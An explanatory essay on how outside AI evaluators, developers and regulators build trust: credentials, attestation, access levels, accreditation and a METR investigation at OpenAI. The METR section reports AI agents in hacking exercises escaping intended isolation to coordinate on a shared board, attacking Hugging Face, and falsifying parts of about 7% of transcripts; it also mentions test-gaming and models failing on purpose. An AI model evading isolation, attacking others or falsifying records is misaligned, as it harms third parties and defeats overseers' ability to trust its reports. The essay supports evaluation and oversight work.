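# How AI evaluators and developers with no prior relationship can establish trusted credentials

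## What strangers must establish before they can rely on each other

In an external AI evaluation, someone outside the company that built an AI system tests the system or examines the company's safety practices. Users, insurers, investors and governments have few other ways to check a developer's claims about its product. The practice is new. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of the most capable systems, called frontier systems, use only public information and products. When a developer does share more, it is usually under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

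An evaluator and a developer with no prior ties start with no basis for relying on each other. An *evaluator* is any person or organisation outside the developer that tests or examines its AI systems. A *relying party* is anyone who acts on a result without having produced it, such as a regulator, a customer or an insurer. A *credential* is a checkable statement by an issuer that a named party has a stated identity, competence or permission. Credentials inform trust but are not the same as trust. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document from the body that writes the internet's technical standards, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues treat trust as a choice one party makes about another, and trustworthiness as a quality of the other party that may or may not justify that choice.

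### A secret test and a secret model

Suppose an evaluator has written several hundred prompts to test whether a language model will help someone carry out a cyberattack, and has shown them to nobody. A developer in another country has trained a language model and keeps its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produced and that define the model, on its own servers. The evaluator and the developer have never worked together. A regulator in the evaluator's country will act on the test result, which makes the regulator the relying party.

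The easiest arrangement is for the evaluator to send its prompts through the developer's API, the online interface that customers' software uses. The developer's servers then receive every prompt in plain text, and the evaluator has only a promise that nobody will log the prompts or train on them. If the developer instead gives the evaluator the model's weights, the developer must rely on the evaluator's promise not to misuse them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report that developers tend to give weights only to evaluators with whom they have deep relationships. They know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to keep a test secret.

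*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines this deadlock using sets of information. The developer (the model's owner) has a set P_M that it wants to keep from the evaluator and a set R_M that it needs from the evaluator. The evaluator has corresponding sets, P_E and R_E. If P_M ∩ R_E is not empty, the evaluator needs something the developer wants to hide, and the reverse is true if P_E ∩ R_M is not empty. When neither intersection is empty, the two have a *mutual privacy problem*.

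The weights, the architecture and the training data all belong to P_M, and an evaluator may have good reasons to ask for any of them. The developer's legitimate needs are less obvious, since it has no explicit need to read the evaluator's prompts. But Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as information, and the developer needs assurance that the evaluator will stay within agreed limits and protect what it sees. The simplest way to get it is to watch the evaluator work, which reveals the prompts. A good part of what the strangers lack is therefore assurance rather than data, which is hopeful because a third party or a machine might supply an assurance without revealing either side's secrets.

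### Six questions

Before the regulator can use the result, somebody has to settle the following.

1. Is each party who it claims to be? Both sides need to know. An impostor posing as a testing institute could walk off with access to an unreleased model, and an evaluator connected to the wrong server would report on somebody else's product.

2. Is the evaluator competent, independent and secure? The developer cares most about security, since a break-in at the evaluator exposes whatever the developer shared. The regulator cares about competence and independence. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, set a demanding standard for independence: evaluators use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing power. They must also be able to repeat their tests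 and to keep going over time. An honest institute that runs its tests on credits the developer can withdraw falls short of this.

3. Is the tested model the one in use? The developer knows. The evaluator and the regulator do not, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that the developer has a motive to swap versions, because the model that does best in a safety test may not be the one that sells best. Meeting on neutral ground does not settle the matter either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre that both parties trust not to leak, and finds that it may still be difficult to ensure that the right model is inside it.

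4. Was the agreed test run? The developer wants to know that the evaluator did not, for instance, use its queries to reconstruct confidential details of the model. The evaluator wants to know that the replies really came from the model, in answer to its prompts. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, write the claim at issue as a formula, Output = Program(Input). Someone at a distance sees the output and has to decide whether the equation holds.

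5. Is the result reported in full? This is chiefly the regulator's worry. Trask and colleagues recall that one frontier laboratory tested 27 private variants of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published the top scorer. Every one of those scores could have been accurate and the published one would still have misled.

6. Does the result still hold after an update? The regulator needs the answer, and so does the evaluator, whose name stays on the report. An audit conclusion that was accurate on the day can mislead within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues observe. They want every finding to carry its assumptions with it and to lapse when one of them fails.

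### Four statements with similar names

No single credential settles all six questions. Four kinds come up constantly, and their names are easy to confuse.

| Kind of statement | Issuer | Content in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An authoritative body that assesses evaluators and certifiers | This evaluator is competent to test language models for help with cyberattacks. |
| Certification | A third party that assesses products, organisations or people | The developer's arrangements for protecting its weights meet the listed requirements. |
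| Audit attestation | An auditor, who signs an opinion | The developer's claim that it tested every release before launch is accurate. |
| Remote attestation | The hardware of a computer, which signs a report | This machine is running software with the following fingerprint. |

Accreditation applies to the evaluator, not to the developer's model. Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the international definition, which covers competence, impartiality and consistent operation in specific activities only. Accreditation for testing medical devices, for example, would not cover an evaluator's work on AI models. Certification can apply to the model, the company or a member of staff.

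An audit attestation covers only one claim, and its value depends on how thoroughly the auditor checked it. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, cites the accounting firm PwC's advice that such a report specify the type of assurance, the scope of the procedures and the framework used. For the same purpose, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how far an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the developer. Remote attestation involves no human opinion, so it cannot show that a test was any good.

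The word "attestation" causes confusion because standards bodies use it for issuing any statement that something meets requirements, accountants use it for the auditor's opinion, and engineers use it for the hardware report. Gaia-X's *Attestation* includes a note, taken from the international standard, that even a formal statement of conformity does not by itself give the reader a legal guarantee.

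ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines a third party as someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. This is stricter than everyday use, because an assessment by an outside consultant is still first-party, the same category as a developer testing itself, if the developer hires the consultant and controls the work. Much published work on AI auditing is less precise. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems after their integration into larger ones, found that over half of the documents do not specify who the auditor is.

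### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The fingerprint in the table is a *hash*, a short string of fixed length, often 64 characters, that a hash function computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single digit of the weights gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash or to recover the weights from it. The developer can therefore give the evaluator the hash of its weights before the test without revealing anything useful about them. If the model serving customers next month has the same hash, it has the same weights. But if the developer computes that later hash on its own machine and emails the result, the evaluator is back to taking the developer's word.

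A *digital signature* ties a document to whoever signed it, and it works in steps:

1. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone.
2. It computes the hash of the document and combines that hash with the private key. The output is the signature.
3. Anyone with the document, the signature and the public key can run a check, which succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly this document.

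A successful check shows where the document came from and that nobody altered it afterwards. It does not show that the contents are true.

A signature also doesn't establish who the signer is, because anybody can generate a pair of keys and claim to be the developer. A *digital certificate* is a short document, signed by an issuer, stating that a given public key belongs to a given party. The secure processors that Trask and colleagues describe leave the factory with secret numbers burned into them, from which each chip derives its private key, and the manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys. When such a chip signs the hash of the software it is running, a distant evaluator can check that the signature came from genuine hardware. This is remote attestation in outline, and it means the evaluator doesn't have to trust the hash the developer emailed.

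### Who vouches for the voucher

To check the issuer's signature on a certificate, the evaluator needs the issuer's public key, and to be sure of that key it needs a certificate from another issuer. A *chain of trust* is a series of parties, each vouching for the next. The chain begins with a *root of trust*, which is a party, device or assumption that people trust without further proof. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the similar term *trust anchor*, which its glossary defines as "an authoritative entity for which trust is assumed".

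Institutions run into the same regress. When an evaluator shows its accreditation, a developer who has never heard of the accreditation body still needs to know who vouches for that body. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, says accreditation bodies show their competence by following international criteria, but somebody has to judge whether they do. According to ISO/IEC, an accreditation body's authority can come from government, public authorities, contracts, market acceptance or the owners of a certification scheme. The chain of certificates therefore ends in something people already accept, and two strangers in different countries may not accept the same things.

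This is the *bootstrapping problem*, the difficulty of making the first trusted link when each possible voucher would itself need a voucher. It also arises when both parties hold secrets, because each would like the other to go first. Birkholz and colleagues, writing about the design of computer protocols, note that when two machines each want proof about the other, one has to start with evidence that is "safe to share with an untrusted entity in order to bootstrap the sequence".

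One way to stop the regress is to agree on a root and accept the risk. Both sides might accept a chip manufacturer, for example. If the chip's secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, the reports that depend on them lose their value. The root may also have closer ties to one party than the other would like. Trask and colleagues describe a pilot much like the running example. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested a proprietary Google DeepMind model on private prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Google's own services signed and verified the hardware's report. The paper, which Google and AVERI staff wrote together, acknowledges that this increased the trust everyone had to place in Google.

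A record built up over time can serve as a root of trust. The parties start with low-stakes exchanges and raise the stakes if nothing goes wrong. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial that followed this pattern. The UK's AI Safety Institute provided a biology dataset and Anthropic provided a model, GPT-2, but both were already public, so neither side risked a secret. The software supplier OpenMined worked on this trial and on the later Google pilot, where both the model and the prompts were confidential. The drawback is that a newcomer needs someone to give it the first small job.

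The remaining option is to reduce the amount of trust needed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device that would guarantee to both parties that each learns only the final result of the evaluation, so a dishonest partner could take much less. Some trust is still necessary. Trask and colleagues note that their own secure hardware could be defeated if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer colluded. But the evaluator in the example may find it easier to trust two large firms not to collude than to trust a developer it has never met.

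### Why publishing everything is no way out

If the developer published its weights and the evaluator its prompts, anyone could rerun the test, and most of these difficulties would shrink. But the developer would lose an asset that cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train, and it could not take the weights back if someone used them to cause harm. The evaluator could no longer rely on its test, because models might be trained on the published questions. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models, and other work showing that leaks inflate scores. Prompts about weapons or cyberattacks may also contain dangerous information.

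Publishing the method without the prompts also carries a risk, because a developer could make its system behave differently during the test. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars detected the official test from signs such as steering-wheel position and speed, and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. An AI developer would not need such detection software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

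But nobody can judge the quality of a test they cannot see, and NTIA suggests that openness about audit methods and goals may be the most important check on quality. Bucknall and colleagues accept much of this and would let the degree of openness vary with the sensitivity of the subject. They also note that a developer could publish an arbitrary identifier for each model version without revealing anything about its design. Such partial openness is easy and worthwhile, but it still leaves confidential material that only a few people can examine. Brundage and colleagues add that much of this material takes expert judgement to interpret, so the regulator ends up relying on someone with access it lacks.

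### Five positions

People who work on this problem look for the first trust in five places.

- Contracts and repeated work: the parties sign a narrow agreement, and the developer widens access as the evaluator proves reliable.
- Accreditation and certification: an established body vouches for the evaluator or the developer, an approach close to that of *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues that developers cannot earn trust by vouching for themselves.
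- Government authority: the state uses its legal powers to open the developer's doors, either to its own staff or to an independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside body that a public authority designates or licenses to assess AI systems.
- Secure hardware and cryptography: the parties rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer meant to keep its contents secret and unaltered even from the machine's owner, or on a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the data behind it.
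- Testing without permission: the evaluator works with whatever the public can already reach and never asks the developer to let it in.

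## Trust built through contracts and repeated work

Many developers and established evaluators believe that deep access is safe only with people whose conduct the developer already knows, so they would have a new evaluator start with a small job and earn deeper access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, set out much of this reasoning in a 2025 report on third-party assessments. The Forum wrote that assessors must "demonstrate their capacity to responsibly handle privileged access before receiving it". Taken literally, this requirement recreates the bootstrapping problem, because the most convincing way to demonstrate that capacity is to have had privileged access before. A small first job avoids the problem if the developer can tolerate a leak of whatever the job reveals.

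Developers have a precedent for their caution. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the case as its example of accidental exposure. Meta had checked the recipients' identities but had done little to limit what they could do with the files.

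How much access an evaluator needs depends on the job. A developer may want someone to confirm its own results by rerunning its tests, checking that they measure what they should, or reviewing the reasoning behind a release. Or it may want an outsider to study the same question with different methods, which usually takes more hands-on use of the model, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Developers also bring in outsiders to supplement their own staff, such as a biologist who helps design a test of weapons knowledge. The biologist builds a record with the developer, but if the developer controls the work, the regulator gets only a first-party assessment.

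### An engagement from selection to publication

If the evaluator with the secret cyberattack prompts approaches the developer, the developer first decides whether to work with it. Forum members say they weigh the assessor's qualifications along with the risk, the model and the planned release, and look for expertise in both the particular danger and testing. The Forum says few organisations can offer both securely.

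Security vetting comes next. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers screen the people who will have access and assess the evaluator's "security posture", meaning how well it protects its own systems. The developer will want to know where the evaluator stores transcripts, who holds the login credentials and how quickly it would report a break-in. Access decisions are still ad hoc, so an evaluator that satisfies one developer may not satisfy the next.

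The two sides then sign a confidentiality agreement, and they may add rules of engagement that list what the evaluator is allowed to do. Hurel and colleagues would have the contract forbid *distillation* (training a copycat model on the original's answers) and require the evaluator to destroy its data afterwards and to tell the developer about any dangerous capability within a set number of hours. In return, they suggest legal protection for good-faith research. An evaluator who works for several developers can also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and this kind of leak is hard to cover in a contract.

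The developer now sets the level of access. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let the evaluator either connect through an API, using an account that expires automatically, or work in a supervised room at the developer's offices.

Testing is often rushed. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, says evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Charnock and colleagues found that the outside evaluators of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had one week of access. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find the obvious weaknesses but have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. If the evaluator in the example finds nothing after a week, the regulator has learned little.

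The developer then reviews the draft report and may ask for cuts. It has good reasons to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but it also has an interest in looking good. Readers who see only the final report cannot tell which motive led to a cut unless the evaluator describes what was removed.

Publication comes last, if it happens at all. Some evaluators put full reports on their own websites. In other cases, the public sees only a mention in the *system card*, the document that a developer releases with a new model. NPR found that system cards can include little detail about how the results were obtained.

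### Three levels of access

Developers and evaluators need shared terms for the access an evaluator will get. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it (a later section covers the legal duties behind the code). Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels. Each specifies how deeply the evaluator can access the model and how much confidential information it receives, and assumes at least 20 business days for the work.

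| Level | What the evaluator can do | Example in the cyberattack test | Matching term in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts, read answers and reasoning, switch safety filters off | Run the secret prompts on a version of the model without refusal training | "best practice" |
| AL2, grey-box | Also train the model on chosen data and see the probabilities behind its words | Train it on hacking exercises, then test again for abilities that prompts alone missed | "the state of the art" |
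| AL3, white-box | Also read and alter the model's internal activity | Look inside for signs that the model is failing on purpose | "more innovative" |

They think AL1 might suit a minor update and AL2 a model with a marked jump in ability. They would reserve AL3 for the largest jumps, for releases that depend on the evaluation, or for cases where privacy technology can protect the model's internals. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

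Evaluators need model access, information and time, and more of one doesn't make up for less of another. An evaluator who has read every document about a model but can only send it prompts may miss a hidden trigger planted in it, and an evaluator with only four days can make little use of extensive documentation. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within developers' reach today, because API access and confidentiality agreements can contain most of the added risk. They acknowledge that the word probabilities released at AL2 can let an evaluator work out the model's size and parts of its design.

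Charnock and colleagues match their levels to the EU code based on their own interpretation, and they accept that others may read it differently. Even their lowest level, which they regard as the minimum the code allows, includes twenty business days, so the one-week evaluations fall short of it. The labels also lack a settled meaning. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but put the model's raw reasoning at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put it at AL1. An evaluator whose contract promised "AL1" could therefore get the reasoning from one developer and not from another.

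### What each kind of access puts at risk

For a developer deciding how far to let a stranger in, the level matters less than what could go wrong. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, built a matrix to help with that decision. They consulted 39 experts, ran three workshops in late 2025 and had Google's financial support. The matrix sets kinds of access against kinds of harm. "High" means that the access is a primary means of doing the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access makes the harm appreciably easier, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. Part of it looks like this:

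| Access given | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

Suppose the evaluator in the example asks to read the model's internals. The risk of theft is rated high because someone who can read the weights may be able to copy them. The developer would then consult the list of controls against theft, which includes secure hardware, a work environment that blocks exports, logs of every session and a clause on destroying data. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for the technical controls and both parties jointly responsible for nearly everything else.

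Prompting is among the least risky kinds of access overall, although it scores high in one column because people can use prompts to bypass a model's safeguards. Changing the model's internals is the riskiest. As trust grows, a developer can sensibly start by letting an evaluator prompt the model and leave access to change its internals until last.

The ratings are expert judgement. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, say that some of the threats are hypothetical and note that their real-world examples don't necessarily come from third-party evaluations. The LLaMA leak comes closest to such an evaluation, but Meta had handed over whole model files, which few developers of closed models would now do. The matrix helps a developer match precautions to risks, but it doesn't show how often evaluators cause harm.

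### AEF-1 and the four-day test

Evaluators have tried to set a floor from their side. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard called AEF-1, which Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote in 2025. It lists "minimum operating conditions" for an outside evaluation. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, the evaluator must have enough technical access to assess the particular characteristics it is testing. The standard also recommends that the developer share whatever is relevant from the following:

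- the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message
- information about the training process and the training data
- the results of the developer's own evaluations
- weaknesses that the developer already knows about.

If customers can train the model further on their own data, evaluators should be able to do the same. Otherwise, they would be testing a less risky product than the one on sale.

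AEF-1 also includes a list of questions about evaluation conditions and conflicts of interest, and several evaluators have voluntarily adopted it. NPR reports on one such disclosure, by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology. SecureBio evaluated OpenAI's Astra before its public release in September 2026. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment but ended up with four.

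The standard did not get SecureBio more time, but it put the shortfall on record in a form that a regulator who had never dealt with either party could use. OpenAI knows from experience how far it can trust an evaluator, but a regulator does not have that experience. A completed AEF-1 disclosure gives the regulator something to judge, although it is still the evaluator's own account.

### METR inside OpenAI

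An investigation in the summer of 2026 is the fullest recent example of the access an established relationship can give evaluators. OpenAI was running AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates how capable and dangerous AI systems are.

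Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. Greenblatt was under contract to METR. The three arrived on 29 July, sixteen days after the events they were studying had ended. Someone with no prior relationship would be very unlikely to have completed vetting and agreed a contract in that time.

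OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit. After reading the team's first report, it invited them back for two days in August to clear up questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data and to run more experiments. The team complained in its second report that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back for another two days with a fuller set of transcripts. Trust grew within a single engagement, as the theory of growing trust describes, and METR says the wider data greatly strengthened the result. By the end, the team had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning.

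METR took no payment but accepted free API credits from OpenAI, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a press report, adds that the analysis ran on a model from the family that had taken part in the attack. The investigators needed AI help because three people could not have read that much material in the time. METR delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

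There was a good deal that the team could not check:

- OpenAI set the range of dates. Earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans for fixing the problem were all out of scope.
- OpenAI was writing its own report on the incident. METR did not see it before publication and could not confirm what it claimed.
- The data left out a small fraction of the agents' communication and activity.
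- The agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though all the falsification it found was small in scale.

A similar limit came up in an earlier evaluation. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but METR could not inspect those results itself.

METR and OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, and that OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. METR states at the top of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This statement is useful because it lets readers rely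 on METR's judgement of the cuts instead of OpenAI's.

METR writes in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It says these considerations affected decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms for access" and for taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash.

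The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned remedies would work. This could take weeks or months, so METR does not present six days as enough for a full inquiry. It sees narrower first inquiries as a way to get basic facts out sooner. The OpenAI investigation did well by that measure, because the public learned what the agents had done from people outside the company who had read the evidence. The investigators had no mandate to determine whether OpenAI has since fixed the cause.

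### Evaluators with a desk at the developer

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to go further by placing independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that month that his company would give outsiders similar access. An *embedded evaluator* works at the developer for a long period with roughly the access of an employee, and can observe a model's training, follow decisions as people make them and question staff directly. A visiting team such as METR's has to reconstruct all that afterwards from whatever the developer provides.

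Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, within a week. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead work that includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in capacity for this work over five years. Anthropic also says that many details "are still being worked out" and that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

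By the start of October, the pledges had not moved far beyond this. Anthropic had a budget and a partner, Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is non-exclusive and that Anthropic promised to name more evaluators "in the coming weeks". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding to take part in some of the work. OpenAI had only stated an intention, and NPR, writing at about the end of September, still described Altman as interested in such an arrangement.

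Embedding evaluators would ease several of the problems in the METR case, especially the short visits and the reliance on data selected by the developer. But it makes other problems worse, because an evaluator with an employee's access learns more secrets, which gives the developer more reason to choose someone it already knows. NPR points out that Accenture was already helping to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A later section discusses how much payment and prior ties influence an evaluator's findings.

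### The newcomer and the closed door

An obvious objection is that newcomers are shut out, since only developers can supply the record that developers want. This keeps the field tiny. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. People in such a small field also get to know one another. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Such ties may reassure a developer, but a regulator would see them as a reason for doubt.

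Evaluators who gain access can later lose it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Companies can use this power without revoking anyone's access, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful in its first evaluation.

Defenders of the gradual approach reply that staged pilots and published terms can help a newcomer get started. OpenMined's path from a public model and public data to a confidential Google pilot shows that the first step can require almost nothing of a developer. A newcomer can also prepare by testing models whose weights anyone may download, which shows technical skill but not the discretion that developers care a great deal about. It might then ask for prompt-only access to a minor update, which is near the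 bottom of both the access levels and the RUSI matrix. Published terms let the newcomer see in advance what security and paperwork the developer will expect, and Charnock and colleagues add that shared standards leave less to negotiate.

Pilots are a fairly convincing answer to the problem of how new evaluators can enter the field, provided that some developer wants more of them. The Frontier Model Forum says the field needs more people who combine AI skills with expertise in areas such as biology, and Anthropic says it will take on further partners. But nothing in the published terms obliges a developer to offer a pilot, or to offer another after the first.

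The reply is much weaker on withdrawal of access. AEF-1 put SecureBio's lost day on record but could not restore it. Good security practice can also conflict with continued access. Hurel and colleagues want every evaluator's access to expire on a fixed date because attackers can exploit forgotten accounts. They also list long-term prompting as a separate risk, since it lets someone extract information bit by bit. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep stable access to the same model even after a newer one replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests. A contract could reconcile the two by setting a renewal date and the grounds on which the developer may refuse to renew. The developer would still have to agree to it, which is why Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

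## Trust borrowed from accreditation and certification bodies

An evaluator's good record with one developer means little to the next developer, and less to a regulator in another country. Supporters of accreditation think strangers can manage without a shared history if both recognise the body that checked one of them. UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". The principle already works across borders for ordinary goods. According to the Swiss Accreditation Service's *The accreditation network*, South Korea or the United States can accept a Swiss test report without repeating the test.

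*Closing the AI Trust Gap* gives an economic reason for wanting something similar in AI. It draws on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount them all. A developer that spends heavily on safety then earns no more than one that only advertises it. Publishing more doesn't solve the problem, because documenting a system's weaknesses helps rivals and anyone who might sue, and readers still have only the company's word. A certificate from a body that both sides recognise would let buyers identify the careful developer. The same reasoning applies to evaluators, since careful and careless testing firms can produce reports that look much alike.

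### From the accreditation body to the test report

Each kind of organisation in the chain, starting with the accreditation body itself, has its own international standard.

| Organisation | Standard it must meet | What it might issue in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation of the evaluator for cyberattack tests on language models |
| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | A report on how the model answered the secret prompts |
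| Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | A report on whether the developer's server room follows agreed rules |
| Product certifier | ISO/IEC 17065 | A certificate that this version of the model meets listed requirements |
| Management-system certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | A certificate that the developer's procedures for managing AI meet a standard |

The evaluator with the secret prompts would most naturally apply for accreditation as a testing laboratory. A laboratory reports what it measured, whereas a product certifier also decides whether the measurements are good enough. If the regulator receives only a test report, it has to make that decision itself.

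### Who checks the accreditation bodies

EU Regulation 765/2008 requires each member state to appoint a single national accreditation body. Italy's is Accredia, which works under that regulation and ISO/IEC 17011. But an appointment by the Italian government gives a developer in California no particular reason to trust Accredia.

Accreditation bodies gain recognition abroad through *peer evaluation*, in which they inspect one another. A national body usually applies first to its regional group. According to the rules of ILAC, until recently the world association for laboratory accreditation, the inspectors are generally senior staff of other accreditation bodies who spend time at the applicant's office. They read the applicant's documents, accompany it when it assesses a laboratory or certifier, and examine how it reaches decisions. An applicant that passes signs a mutual recognition arrangement,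 whose signatories treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. IAAC, the regional group for the Americas, re-evaluates its members every four years.

On 1 January 2026 a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), took over this work from ILAC and from IAF, the equivalent association for certifiers. European Accreditation's *Global ACI Recognition* lists 126 accreditation bodies as full members that month, along with six regional groups, which also undergo peer evaluation. The arrangement covers eleven kinds of work, including testing, calibration and biobanking. None is specific to AI, so an AI tester would fall under the general category for laboratories.

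A regulator can rely on the whole system by adding one sentence to a regulation. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) offers model wording that requires results to come from bodies whose accreditor has signed the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". The regulator in the example would then need no prior knowledge of the evaluator or of the accreditation body in the evaluator's country.

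In peer evaluation, members vouch for one another, so the regress described earlier becomes circular, and trust depends on governments and industries accepting the group as a whole. Members have a reason to inspect each other seriously, because one careless body could devalue everyone's accreditations, but they also have a reason to be lenient, because the group will later inspect the inspectors' own employers. A peer team can confirm that a body follows sound general procedures, but it cannot supply expertise in testing AI if none of the peers has any.

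### An application by the unknown evaluator

Suppose the accreditation body in the evaluator's country is willing to assess tests on language models. The application would run roughly as follows.

1. The evaluator proposes a scope, such as "testing language models for assistance with cyberattacks, using prompts". Accreditation for this scope would not cover biology tests or examination of a model's internal activity.

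2. The accreditation body reviews the evaluator's documents. These cover its methods, its staff's qualifications, its conflicts of interest and its treatment of confidential material.

3. An assessor watches the evaluator's staff run a test. The assessor has to understand the work well enough to spot mistakes, and accreditation bodies may need outside help with this. When UKAS began accrediting certifiers of AI management systems, it invited technical experts to contribute.

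4. The evaluator takes a proficiency test, in which a separate organisation gives the same problem to several laboratories and compares their answers. The standard for such organisations is ISO/IEC 17043. For this evaluator, the problem might be a model with a planted weakness that only the organiser knows about.

5. People who did not carry out the assessment decide whether to grant accreditation.

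6. The accreditation body returns at intervals to check that the work is still sound. This is called surveillance. If standards slip, the body can suspend the accreditation, narrow its scope or withdraw it.

An evaluator could complete all six steps without help from a frontier developer. It could demonstrate its methods on a model with public weights, using old prompts it no longer needs to keep secret. This is the strongest argument for accreditation as an answer to the bootstrapping problem, because under the contract approach only a developer can give a newcomer its first chance.

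People taking an ordinary proficiency test know they are being examined and may work more carefully than usual. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, suggest hiding some test cases in an evaluator's routine work. They take forensic laboratories as their model for proficiency testing.

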